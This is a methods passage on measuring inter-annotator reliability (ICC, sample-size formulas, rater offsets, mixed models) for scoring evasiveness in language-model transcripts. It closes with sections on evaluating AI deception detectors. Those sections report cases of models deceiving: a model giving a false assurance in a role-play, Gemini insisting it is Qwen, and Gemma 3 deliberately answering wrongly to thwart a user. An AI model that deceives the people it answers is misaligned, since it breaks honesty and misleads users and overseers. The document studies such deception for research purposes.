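Researchers can calculate an interval for consistency in a fully crossed study from the ratio F = BMS/EMS, which is 11.0 for the six transcripts. Dividing F by a critical value of the F distribution (3.58 for 5 and 15 degrees of freedom) gives a lower limit of 3.07, and multiplying F by another (6.43 for 15 and 5) gives an upper limit of 70.7. Substituting these limits for F in (F − 1)/(F + k − 1), with k = 4, gives an interval of 0.34 to 0.95 for one annotator's score. The Spearman–Brown formula converts this to 0.68 to 0.99 for the mean of four annotators' scores.

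The ICC for absolute agreement has no equally simple confidence interval, because its error comes from two separately estimated variances. Shrout and Fleiss use an approximation. A Monte Carlo interval is more flexible. A program draws thousands of sets of variance components from their estimated sampling distribution, computes the ICC for each set, and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the limits.

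Researchers can compute a confidence interval for Krippendorff's alpha by bootstrapping over whole transcripts. To plan a larger study, they can repeatedly draw the planned number of transcripts from the pilot data, with replacement, and see how widely alpha varies.

This interval leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of annotators. Resampling annotators too is awkward with a small panel, because an annotator drawn twice agrees perfectly with their own duplicate. A rough check is to recompute alpha with each annotator left out in turn. For the Shrout and Fleiss ratings, interval alpha is 0.15 with all four annotators but ranges from −0.02 to 0.28 depending on which one is left out.

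### How many transcripts for a given precision?

Bonett (2002), in *Sample size requirements for estimating intraclass correlations with desired precision*, gives an approximate number of subjects for an interval of a chosen width. The estimated ICC has a sampling variance of roughly

2(1 − ρ)²(1 + (k − 1)ρ)² / (k(k − 1)(n − 1))

where ρ is the expected ICC for one annotator, k the number of annotators and n the number of transcripts. A 95% interval is 2 × 1.96 standard errors wide. Setting this equal to the desired width w and solving for n gives

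n = 1 + 8 × 1.96² × (1 − ρ)²(1 + (k − 1)ρ)² / (k(k − 1)w²)

Suppose the researchers expect a consistency of 0.71 with four annotators and want an interval 0.20 wide, from about 0.61 to 0.81. The numerator is 30.73 × 0.29² × 3.13² = 25.32, and the denominator is 4 × 3 × 0.04 = 0.48. Dividing and then adding 1 gives n = 53.8, so they need 54 transcripts.

For researchers who have no idea what ICC to expect, Gwet recommends planning for the value that makes the interval widest. With four annotators, that value is one third, which requires 115 transcripts. The formula is based on a typical width, so many studies of the planned size will have a somewhat wider interval. A larger sample gives some protection against this.

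A language model can produce another transcript for almost nothing, so the annotators' reading time is most of the cost. The total number of ratings is a fair measure of that time. For the same ICC and width, the formula gives:

| Annotators per transcript | Transcripts | Total ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 200 |
| 3 | 65 | 195 |
| 4 | 54 | 216 |
| 5 | 49 | 245 |
| 10 | 41 | 410 |

The row for two annotators includes a correction that adds 5ρ transcripts when the expected ICC is high. The documentation for *prec_icc*, a function in the presize package for the statistics program R, describes this correction.

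These totals fit what Walter, Eliasziw and Donner found: two or three observations per subject minimise the total when reliability is about 0.40 or higher. At an expected ICC of 0.29, four annotators would give the smallest total. Gwet generally advises using about five raters. For a total of 140 ratings, he prefers five raters and 28 subjects to ten raters and 14 subjects. At an ICC of 0.71, the formula gives an interval about 0.27 wide for the first design and about 0.35 wide for the second.

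None of these calculations includes the uncertainty about offsets, so they suit a study of consistency. A team that needs absolute agreement would be unwise to use only two or three annotators.

Walter and colleagues' own formula, in *Sample size and optimal designs for reliability studies* (1998), answers a different question, which is how many transcripts it takes to show that the ICC exceeds a minimum ρ₀ if its true value is ρ₁:

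n = 1 + 2(z_α + z_β)²k / ((k − 1)(ln C)²), with C = (1 + kρ₀/(1 − ρ₀)) / (1 + kρ₁/(1 − ρ₁))

Four annotators need to rate 29 transcripts to show that the ICC exceeds 0.50, assuming a true ICC of 0.71, a one-sided 5% test (z_α = 1.645) and an 80% chance of success (z_β = 0.842). Under the same assumptions, showing that it exceeds 0.60 takes 89 transcripts, about three times as many.

### Twelve dialogues with two annotators each

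In *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System*, Bonzi, Bourgeade and colleagues (2026) had people check a language model's ratings of practice consultations between medical students and patients. Some dialogues were recordings of students and others came from language models. Six annotators without medical training each rated four of the twelve dialogues from 1 to 5 on three criteria, so each dialogue had two raters. The ICCs were 0.131 for naturalness, −0.134 for fluency and −0.040 for coherence.

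A share of variance can't be negative, but an estimate of one can. It falls below zero when the dialogues' mean scores vary less than the disagreement within dialogues would produce by chance. The true value is then probably low, but twelve dialogues can't show how low. If these are one-way coefficients for a single rating, their approximate 95% intervals are:

| Criterion | ICC | Approximate 95% interval |
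|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.131 | −0.44 to 0.63 |
| Fluency | −0.134 | −0.63 to 0.45 |
| Coherence | −0.040 | −0.57 to 0.52 |

The study can rule out high reliability, but it can't distinguish useless ratings from moderately reliable ones. Bonzi and colleagues say agreement was weak because linguistic quality is subjective. That may be true, but agreement could also have been weak because the dialogues were about equally fluent or because some annotators were stricter than others.

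The mean human ratings for coherence also correlated at 0.76 with the language model's ratings. If that is the true correlation, the mean of two annotators' ratings must have a reliability of at least 0.58, and a single annotator's ratings at least 0.41. The two results are compatible only because the interval for coherence is wide enough to include that value. The rank correlation was only 0.45, which suggests that a few dialogues had a large influence on the 0.76.

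By Bonett's formula, two annotators would need to rate about 370 dialogues to measure an ICC near 0.13 to within 0.1. A check on twelve dialogues can reveal confusing instructions, but twelve is too few to establish whether the criteria are reliable.

### Three ways to assign transcripts

In a fully crossed design, every annotator scores every transcript. In an incomplete design, different but overlapping groups score different transcripts. In a third design, a separate panel scores each transcript, with no overlap between panels, as can happen on a crowdsourcing site.

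When transcripts have different annotators, ten Hove and colleagues' guidelines add part of the offset variance to the error for relative comparisons:

qσₐ² + σₑ²/k

If every transcript has k annotators, q equals (1 − s)/k, where s is the average proportion of annotators that two transcripts have in common. In a fully crossed design, where every annotator rates every transcript, s is 1 and q is 0. If each transcript has a separate panel, s is 0 and q is 1/k, so all of the offset variance counts as error and consistency equals absolute agreement. Ten Hove and colleagues call the coefficient with this error term ICC(Q,k).

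The table applies this to 100 transcripts with four scores each, using the variances from the Shrout and Fleiss ratings. The last column gives the typical error in the average score of the whole set.

| Design | Workload | Reliability of the order, from unadjusted means | Error in the set's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully crossed | 4 people, 100 transcripts each | 0.91 | 1.1 points |
| Incomplete | 8 people, 50 transcripts each | 0.74 | 0.8 points |
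| Separate panels | 400 people, 1 transcript each | 0.62 | 0.1 points |

All three designs need 400 ratings. A fully crossed panel is the best for ranking transcripts because the same four annotators' offsets shift every transcript's score equally, but that shared shift also makes it the worst for estimating average evasiveness. With separate panels, the offsets distort comparisons between individual transcripts but largely average out over the set. A researcher who only wants to know a model's average evasiveness may therefore do better with many annotators who each rate very few transcripts.

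With separate panels, researchers cannot estimate or remove the offsets afterwards. They can plan the sample size for a one-way ICC with the exact methods in *Sample size requirements for the design of reliability studies*, which also account for costs.

### Unequal panels can reverse a ranking

The Shrout and Fleiss table contains a striking example of what different panels can do. Suppose annotators 1 and 4 score transcript 6, while annotators 2 and 3 score transcript 5:

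| Transcript | Scores from the assigned pair | Mean of the pair | Mean of all four annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 and 6 (annotators 2 and 3) | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| 6 | 6 and 7 (annotators 1 and 4) | 6.5 | 4.75 |

The pairs' scores make transcript 6 look one point more evasive than transcript 5, although all four annotators scored transcript 5 higher. The reversal comes entirely from the annotators' offsets. On average, annotators 1 and 4 score 1.9 points above the panel mean, and annotators 2 and 3 score 1.9 points below it. Subtracting these offsets gives 7.4 for transcript 5 and 4.6 for transcript 6, very close to the full panel's result.

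Uneven assignment of annotators can also bias a comparison of conditions. If annotators 1 and 4 scored all the transcripts from the induced half of a study and annotators 2 and 3 scored the rest, the induced half would appear 3.75 points more evasive even if the two halves were identical. Each annotator should therefore get a random share of the transcripts from every condition.

### Linking annotators through shared transcripts

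Researchers can estimate and subtract annotators' offsets only if shared transcripts link the annotators, directly or indirectly. If annotators A and B share some transcripts, and B and C share others, researchers can compare A with C through B.

The guide for medical researchers describes an efficient design in which three pairs of raters each assess a third of the patients. The two members of a pair can be compared with each other, but the pairs have no patients in common. If one pair's scores are higher, its patients may be more severely affected or its raters may be harsher.

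A small change to the assignments would solve this. Six annotators who each score four of twelve transcripts could work in three fixed pairs or be arranged in a ring, with each annotator sharing two transcripts with each neighbour. Both plans take 24 ratings, but only the ring links all six annotators through shared transcripts. The link is weak, because the estimated difference between annotators on opposite sides of the ring would have a standard error of about 1.2 points. Sharing more transcripts strengthens it. If two annotators share m transcripts, the estimated difference between their offsets has a variance of 2σₑ²/m, so with 30 shared transcripts the standard error is about 0.26 points.

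In a larger study, six annotators might have 300 transcripts to score. All six score the same 30, chosen at random, and each of the 15 possible pairs scores a different 18 of the other 270. Each person scores 120 transcripts, for a total of 720 ratings, compared with 1,800 in a fully crossed design. The ranking of the 270 transcripts would have a reliability of about 0.53 without adjustment and about 0.83 after the researchers remove the estimated offsets, nearly as high as if the same two people had scored everything. Researchers should mix the shared 30, unlabeled, into each annotator's work, since people may take more care over transcripts they know are a test.

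A lead researcher who scores every transcript can also link the assistants' scores when each assistant scores only part of the set. The ICC then has its usual meaning only if the lead researcher is interchangeable with the assistants. If the lead researcher is an expert whose scores serve as the standard, that condition isn't met, and the researchers should compare the assistants' scores with the standard instead.

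### Estimating offsets with a mixed model

The mean-square formulas need a complete table of scores, but a linear mixed model can be fitted when some are missing. It represents each score as the same sum of overall mean, transcript effect, annotator offset and residual disagreement, and treats the last three as random draws from normal distributions. Maximum likelihood then finds the variances that make the observed scores most probable, leaving missing scores out of the calculation.

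The model also predicts each annotator's offset and each transcript's adjusted score. It pulls adjusted scores towards the overall mean, more strongly for transcripts with few ratings. This is sensible for estimating a score, because an extreme result from one annotator is probably partly error. It can also reverse the ranking of a transcript with two ratings and one with six, so researchers should report how many ratings each score is based on.

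Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark (2025), in *How to estimate intraclass correlation coefficients for interrater reliability*, tested ways of estimating ICCs from incomplete data. They simulated 48,000 data sets with 30 or 200 subjects and pools of three, five or ten raters. Two or three raters, chosen at random, scored each subject, so up to 80% of the possible ratings were missing. They compared three methods with a conventional one-way analysis of variance:

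| Method | Main results |
|---|---|
| Random-effects model, maximum likelihood | Accurate for both agreement and consistency in every condition; ran in seconds |
| Bayesian hierarchical model | Accurate for consistency, but underestimated agreement with few subjects; took about a minute |
| Common-factor model, maximum likelihood | Overestimated consistency with 80% missing; intervals for agreement far too narrow; sometimes took hours |
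| One-way analysis of variance | Accurate for agreement, but always underestimated consistency |

Ten Hove and colleagues recommend the random-effects model with Monte Carlo intervals and provide R code for it. In a smaller simulation, designs in which one rater scored every subject worked about as well as random assignment.

Their results are a good reason to make this model the default, with some caution when offsets are large. The offset variance in their simulations was never more than half the subject variance, but in the Shrout and Fleiss ratings it is twice the transcript variance. With small pools of raters, even the recommended method's intervals for absolute agreement contained the true value less often than they should.

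They also applied it to the 29 trainee clinicians, each assessed by two of six raters. Absolute agreement for one rater was 0.72, with an interval from 0.47 to 0.90, and consistency was 0.82. The offset variance was 1.09, but its interval was −0.55 to 2.73. Six raters were too few to show whether the offsets were negligible or substantial.

The simulations also assumed that the researchers chose at random which ratings would be missing. If annotators choose their own transcripts, or give up on the most confusing ones, the missing scores may differ systematically from the rest, which can bias the model's estimates.

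### An ordinal mixed model

A linear mixed model subtracts the same number of points at every level of the scale, which is wrong near the ends. Ordinal mixed models avoid this by placing offsets on an underlying continuous scale.

Suppose a transcript has an underlying evasiveness θₜ. Annotator a forms an impression equal to θₜ + bₐ plus random error, where bₐ is the annotator's offset, and turns it into a score according to where it lies between thresholds τ₁, τ₂ and so on. If the random error has a standard normal distribution, the probability of a score of c or lower is

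P(score ≤ c) = Φ(τ_c − θₜ − bₐ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. On a three-point scale with thresholds at −0.5 and 1, an average annotator (b = 0) and a harsh one (b = 1) would on average give these scores:

| Underlying evasiveness | Average annotator | Harsh annotator | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.85 | 2.43 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 2.84 | 2.98 | 0.14 |

The offset is the same in both rows, but it makes little difference to the second transcript because both annotators nearly always give it a 3.

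To correct the scores, the model estimates θₜ from all of a transcript's scores and the offsets of the annotators who gave them, so a 3 from a harsh annotator is weaker evidence of evasiveness than a 3 from a lenient one. Researchers can rank transcripts by θₜ or convert it back to the score expected from an average annotator.

This version assumes that an annotator's offset moves all the thresholds by the same amount. A more flexible version gives each annotator their own thresholds, τₐ,c. It might suit the ratings of beliefs that Plisiecki and colleagues collected, because the three students differed greatly in how often they gave the lowest score. If annotators' impressions follow a normal distribution, one student's boundary between 1 and 2 was a third of a standard deviation above the average item, and the others' were 0.7 and 1.3 standard deviations below it. The students may have differed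 less at higher scores, which a single offset couldn't represent.

Estimating separate thresholds for each annotator takes a lot of data. A ten-point scale has nine thresholds per annotator, so six annotators have 54, and nobody can estimate the boundary between 9 and 10 for an annotator who never used either score. Researchers can use fewer scale points or a model that pulls each annotator's thresholds towards the group's average.

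Both versions need shared transcripts and assume that the annotators are judging the same quality. Adjusting thresholds won't resolve disagreement between annotators who define evasion differently.

An ICC on the underlying scale also doesn't measure the reliability of a panel's mean score, because that mean is calculated from the original points. Ten Hove and colleagues say ICCs for such discrete ratings need more research. For a ten-point scale, the linear model is a reasonable default and the ordinal model is a useful check, especially if many scores are at one end. If the two models rank the transcripts differently, the researchers should look at the transcripts whose rank changed.

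### Evaluators who rotate in groups of three

Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, used an incomplete design to evaluate how well language models interpreted excerpts from interviews with mathematics teachers. Four trained evaluators rated 60 one-sentence interpretations from 1 to 5 on three criteria. Each interpretation received ratings from three of the four evaluators, and each evaluator rated 45 interpretations.

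Consistency for one evaluator, ICC(3,1), was 0.545 for accuracy and 0.492 for both nuance and coherence. For the mean of three evaluators, ICC(3,k), it was 0.782, 0.744 and 0.744. ICC(Q,3) fits the design better than ICC(3,k), because the evaluators rotated and different excerpts had different evaluators. Han and colleagues give this rotation as their reason for using ICC(3,k), but that coefficient assumes that the same people rated everything and so leaves offsets between evaluators out of the error. Ten Hove and colleagues choose a coefficient of the same kind as ICC(Q,3) for a study in which three of eight researchers coded each child's drawing.

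The rotation was well balanced, so using the wrong coefficient may not have distorted the reliability estimate much. Each evaluator skipped 15 interpretations, so each of the four possible trios rated 15, and any two interpretations shared at least two evaluators. This makes q about 0.085. If the reported 0.545 excludes offsets, the reliability for accuracy falls from 0.78 to 0.74 when the offset variance equals the residual variance, and to 0.61 when offsets are as large relative to the residual as in the Shrout and Fleiss ratings.

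The loss would be smaller if the three scores for each interpretation went into three columns regardless of who gave them. The columns then wouldn't correspond to people, so much of the offset variance would already be in the residual, and the reported values would be closer to one-way coefficients even if they were labeled differently.

Han and colleagues also measured how many points automated scores were from the human means. That distance depends on how high or low the evaluators score overall, so this comparison needs ICC(A,3). Their comparison of the five language models could avoid most of this problem if the interpretations were assigned evenly. Each model contributed twelve interpretations, so each trio of evaluators could rate three from every model. Constant differences in how high or low evaluators score would then cancel out of the differences between models.

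## What does rating reliability imply for detecting deception?

Unreliable scores make a feature look like a weaker sign of deception than it is, but reliable scores don't make it a good one.

### How noise shrinks a difference

Suppose deceptive transcripts' true evasiveness scores average 0.8 standard deviations higher than those of honest transcripts (Cohen's d = 0.8), where the standard deviation is that of true scores within one condition. The transcript variance in the Shrout and Fleiss ratings is 2.56, so the standard deviation is 1.6 points and the difference is 1.28 points.

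Random errors leave this average difference intact, because they cancel out over many transcripts, but they spread out the scores within each condition. If a different annotator scores each transcript, a score has a variance of 8.82 and a standard deviation of 2.97 points. The observed difference is then only 1.28/2.97 = 0.43 standard deviations. Statisticians call this shrinkage attenuation, and its formula is

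observed d = true d × √R

where R is the reliability of the scores within a condition. Peters and Gruijters, in *Attenuate a Cohen's d estimate for unreliability in the continuous variable*, document a function for the statistics program R that does this conversion.

d is easier to interpret when converted to a probability. If the scores are normally distributed, a randomly chosen deceptive transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one with probability Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The formula includes √2 because the difference between two independent scores has √2 times the standard deviation of one score.

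| Who scores the transcripts | Within-condition reliability | Observed d | Chance that the deceptive transcript scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody makes errors | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| The same four people score everything | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| One person scores everything | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| A new panel of four for each transcript | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| A new person for each transcript | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.62 |

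Guessing would give 0.50, so in the last row, noise has removed over 40% of the feature's advantage over guessing.

Noise in the ratings also increases the number of transcripts a study needs. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided 5% test, researchers need about 25 transcripts per condition without noise, 40 with four ratings per transcript (reliability 0.62) and 85 with one rating per transcript (reliability 0.29). Using four ratings reduces the number of transcripts but takes 160 ratings per condition instead of 85. A team that only wants to know whether evasiveness is related to deception therefore makes better use of its annotators' time by rating more transcripts once each. Having several annotators rate each transcript is worth the extra work when researchers have to decide about individual transcripts.

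### Which reliability belongs in the formula

*Effect Sizes and Artifacts* explains that Cohen's d divides the difference between two group means by the standard deviation within the groups. R therefore has to be the reliability within each condition, not the reliability calculated from both conditions together.

In the earlier example with a two-point gap between conditions, the pooled ICC was 0.62, but the average within-condition variances give an ICC of only 0.38. Dividing the observed d of 1.57 by the square root of the within-condition ICC recovers the true value of 2.5, while dividing by the square root of the pooled ICC gives only 2.0. The pooled ICC is the right one for a correlation between scores and labels, because a correlation depends on the spread of all the scores together.

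R also has to match the rating design. It should measure consistency if the same annotators score every transcript, and absolute agreement if each transcript has different annotators.

### What a correction for attenuation can show

Researchers can reverse the formula and divide an observed d by √R to estimate how well the feature would separate the conditions if the scores had no error. With a reliability of 0.29, an observed d of 0.43 becomes 0.80. This estimate helps a team decide whether to improve its ratings or look for a better feature.

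The correction doesn't improve anyone's ability to detect deception. An auditor who has one rating per transcript, each from a different person, will still order only 62% of transcript pairs correctly.

Correcting for unreliability doesn't make the evidence stronger, because it scales up the confidence interval along with the estimate. With 50 transcripts per condition, an observed d of 0.43 has a 95% interval from about 0.03 to 0.83, which becomes 0.06 to 1.54 after correction. Uncertainty about the reliability widens the range further. The six-transcript pilot gave an interval from 0.02 to 0.76 for ICC(2,1), and correcting the same 0.43 with those limits would give anything from 0.5 to 3.

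The correction also requires that errors don't depend on the condition, which *Artifacts and Bias in Effect Sizes* calls non-differential error. Suppose annotators can guess which transcripts come from the induced half of the study and score them a point too high. The observed d in the last row of the table would then be 0.77 instead of 0.43, and the correction would raise it to 1.43, above the true value of 0.8.

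### Agreement on cues that do not mark lies

A correction for attenuation can't remove errors that all the annotators share. Chen, Levitan and colleagues (2020), in *Acoustic-Prosodic and Lexical Cues to Deception and Trust*, studied such errors with recorded interviews in which people answered questions such as what their father did for a living. Half the answers were lies. On a crowdsourcing site, 431 listeners judged 5,340 answers, three listeners to each, and were right 49.93% of the time.

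Agreement between listeners did not indicate accuracy. When all three gave the same verdict, as they did for 2,189 answers, they were right 50.75% of the time, which is within the margin of error of 50%.

The listeners agreed only slightly on individual answers, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.135. As a group, though, they tended to trust people who spoke fast or used pleasant words, although neither was a sign of truth. They also tended to trust people with a higher maximum pitch, which was more common in lies. Of the eleven vocal features associated with mistrust, only three were also associated with lying.

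A researcher could make these judgments reliable by averaging the ratings of more listeners. If we treat 0.135 as the reliability of one listener, the Spearman–Brown formula gives 0.76 for the mean of twenty. That mean would reliably measure how truthful an answer sounds, but nothing in the results suggests that it would identify lies.

Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, tested whether people detect lies poorly because they rely on invalid cues or because there are too few valid ones. The interviews offer some support for both explanations. The listeners misread the speakers' voices, but of the 31 cues of all kinds associated with mistrust, 20 were also associated with lying, including hedging phrases. These valid cues were probably too weak to help much, since even a tiny difference can be statistically significant in a sample of 5,340 answers.

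### Annotators who differ in suspicion

Bond and DePaulo (2008) combined results from many experiments on human lies and found that judges differ more in their inclination to believe people than in their ability to detect lies. *It's the deceiver, not the receiver* (2018) replicated this both with judges who heard statements in their native language and with judges who heard them in a foreign one. *Is It the Judge, the Sender, or Just the Individual Message?* (Volz, Reinhard and Müller, 2023) analysed more than 45,000 judgments and found that differences between judges explained 12% of the variance in whether they called a message a lie, but less than 0.01% of the variance in whether they were right.

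In the terms of a rating study, a judge's suspicion is an offset. Suppose two annotators can separate the conditions equally well, with deceptive transcripts making an impression 0.8 standard deviations stronger on both of them. One is trusting and the other suspicious:

| | Trusting annotator | Suspicious annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive transcripts called deceptive | 48% | 79% |
| Honest transcripts called deceptive | 20% | 50% |
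| Correct verdicts, with equal numbers of each | 64% | 64% |

The suspicious annotator catches far more deception by accusing more transcripts, both honest and deceptive, not by being better at telling them apart. The two annotators will also disagree often, and their low agreement doesn't show which of them is better. Researchers should therefore hesitate to drop the annotator who disagrees most with the others, or to promote the one who flags the most deception. It is better to keep both and adjust the analysis for how readily each one accuses.

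This evidence comes from people who judged whether other people were lying. Annotators who score a feature of model transcripts may differ more in ability, especially if some of them know the subject. A nurse is more likely than a layperson to notice that a reply about a drug leaves out a side effect.

### How much verbal cues reveal about human lies

The true difference of 0.8 in the worked example is optimistic for a single feature. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, reviewed 25 years of research on programs that detect human lies from text. They cite earlier meta-analyses that found effects of 0.26 for single word-count cues and 0.49 for verifiable details. The studies of detailedness in the first section found effects of 0.30 and 1.11. If the true effect is 0.26 and a new person scores each transcript with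 a reliability of 0.29, the deceptive transcript will score higher in only 54% of pairs.

Combining cues works better than relying on a single cue. Across 3,653 models from 97 datasets, Loconte and colleagues estimate an average accuracy of 74.4% when half the statements are lies. Structured methods in which trained people code the text reach about 70%. Accuracy here is the share of single statements classified correctly, so these figures aren't comparable with the pair probabilities above. On this accuracy scale, a d of 0.8 corresponds to about 66%.

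Even 74.4% accuracy may be an overestimate. Only 24% of all the models in the review had been tested on an independent dataset, and accuracy was 4.7 percentage points lower in such tests. The labels are also a problem, because just 12% of the reports used statements that researchers could verify, and 26% inferred the labels, in some cases from the impressions of human readers. A cue that predicts those impressions may only predict what people find suspicious, rather than actual deception.

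These figures may not apply to language models. Loconte and colleagues excluded deception by language models from their review because they considered it a separate domain. Many theories of verbal cues to deception depend on human limitations, such as the effort of inventing a story, so researchers have to test each feature again on model transcripts.

### What a deceptive label presupposes

To test a feature, researchers need transcripts known to be deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the field lacks such examples for strategic deception, the kind that worries safety researchers most. They define it as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else in order to achieve some outcome. Labeling a transcript "deceptive" in this sense assumes that the model believed something other than what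 it conveyed, and that it conveyed this because of the effect on the reader's beliefs. Two annotators can agree almost perfectly on the labels, as those in *DECOR* did, without having established what the model believed or why it wrote what it did.

Intent is hard to establish because simpler explanations often fit the same behaviour. A stick insect fools predators without trying to, and a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may only be producing a trained response to the name. To find out whether a behaviour is strategic, Smith and colleagues recommend changing what the model has reason to believe and seeing whether it acts differently. In the imaginary study of a product fault, researchers could tell the model that the customer already knows about the fault. If the model still conceals the fault in the same words, the concealment is less likely to be an attempt to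 change what the customer believes.

Role-play also makes it harder to tell whether a false statement is deceptive, since an actor who says false things on stage isn't deceiving the audience. In one scenario from MASK, a benchmark of model honesty, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who has to tell the President whether classified documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked several models whether such prompts were likely to come from real use, all but one rated most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real users. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the question itself may have made the models more doubtful.

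A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another developer, and found it very difficult to get Gemini to stop claiming to be Qwen. A researcher who knows the model's real identity would label this claim a lie, but it may be closer to an honest mistake.

These problems are worse for language models than for animals. An observer who knows what an animal wants can infer what it believes from what it does. A language model's goals and beliefs are both uncertain, and in a plain conversation its only actions are the statements that might be deceptive.

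The doubts affect the imaginary study because its labels record which runs contained an instruction to deceive. If the model ignored the instruction in a fifth of those runs, a true difference of 0.8 would shrink to about 0.62 even if the annotators made no errors. The annotators' reliability coefficient wouldn't reveal this shrinkage, and correcting for their errors wouldn't reverse it.

### Studying lies or behaviour instead

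Some researchers reply that they can avoid the question of intent by studying lies, statements the model believes to be false. Lies are easier to elicit than strategic deception, and Smith and colleagues consider this approach promising. But it solves only part of the problem, because researchers still have to distinguish a lie from a mistake, decide whether a false line in a role-play counts as a lie, and show that the model's belief hasn't changed between prompts.

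A focus on lies also leaves out deception by omission. Abdulhai and colleagues describe a charity worker who misled a donor without telling an outright lie. Smith and colleagues suggest asking a model follow-up questions and checking the answers for falsehoods. This could expose such an omission, but researchers can't ask follow-up questions about a finished transcript.

Researchers could also define the outcome by behaviour alone. For instance, they could record whether the reply leaves out a fact that the user asked for and that was in the model's instructions. They can check this without any theory of what the model believed. Smith and colleagues concede that behavioural measures may be more fruitful in practice, although a tool based on them wouldn't strictly be a deception detector.

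For most annotation studies, the behavioural definition is the better choice, provided that the conclusions are limited to behaviour. If evasive transcripts omit the recall more often, an auditor who wants complete answers can use that finding whether or not the model meant to mislead. The finding doesn't show that evasiveness would expose a model that hides its aims from its developers, because such a model might take care to sound direct. The rated feature also has to be defined independently of the outcome. If the scoring guide defines evasiveness partly by whether the reply contains the requested fact, evasiveness and omission are linked by definition.

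The model's written reasoning sometimes gives better evidence of intent. If a model writes that it plans to mislead the user, the label is rarely in doubt. But researchers who rely on such statements will label a deceptive transcript honest whenever the model doesn't write down its plan, so their results apply only to models that do.

### When a split panel is informative

An ambiguous transcript can also divide annotators. Smith and colleagues describe a test in which a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says the right answer will help build a weapon, and demands a single-letter answer. Gemma 3 often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. An annotator who focuses on the letter will find this deceptive, while one who focuses on the explanation will find it unusually open.

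Suppose four annotators score a transcript 9, 9, 1 and 1 for evasiveness. The mean is 5, the same as for a transcript that all four scored 5, so both look moderately evasive after averaging, even though no annotator rated the first one that way. The intraclass correlation treats the split as residual disagreement, just as it would treat careless scoring.

Annotators can seem split over a transcript just because some of them score consistently higher than others, so researchers should subtract each annotator's offset (their average score minus the overall average) before looking for splits. In the Shrout and Fleiss table, transcript 1 has scores of 9, 2, 5 and 8. After the offsets are subtracted, the scores are 6.6, 4.8, 6.0 and 6.6, which is fairly close agreement.

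Some splits will also occur by chance. The residual standard deviation in that table is about one point. With normally distributed errors of that size, the four adjusted scores would have a standard deviation above 1.6 in about five of every hundred transcripts. The scores of 9, 9, 1 and 1 have a standard deviation of 4.6. Unless the offsets explain that spread, it is far too large to be due to chance.

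The best test is to have the annotators score the transcript again after a few weeks, without seeing their earlier scores. If the same people give the same high and low scores, they have a stable difference of opinion, and the reasons for it matter. If two of them scored the wrong answer and two scored the admission, the guide combines two features that need separate scores. If they disagree about whether the exchange is fiction, adding annotators would only give a more precise estimate of how many people hold each view.

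A stable split between annotators can be related to deception. A reply that is true but misleading may fool some annotators and alert others, while a plain answer gives them little to disagree about. The mean scores could then be the same in both conditions even though panels split much more often over the deceptive transcripts. Comparing the spread of scores between conditions would show this difference. However, the spread may not help detect deception, since unanimous listeners in the interview study were hardly more accurate than the rest.

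Dropping cases on which raters disagree would make such a comparison impossible and change what the study is about. Chen and colleagues trained a program to predict which answers people trust. Because agreement was low, they used only the 41% of answers on which all three listeners agreed, so the program's average F1 of 66.1% applies only to these clearer cases.
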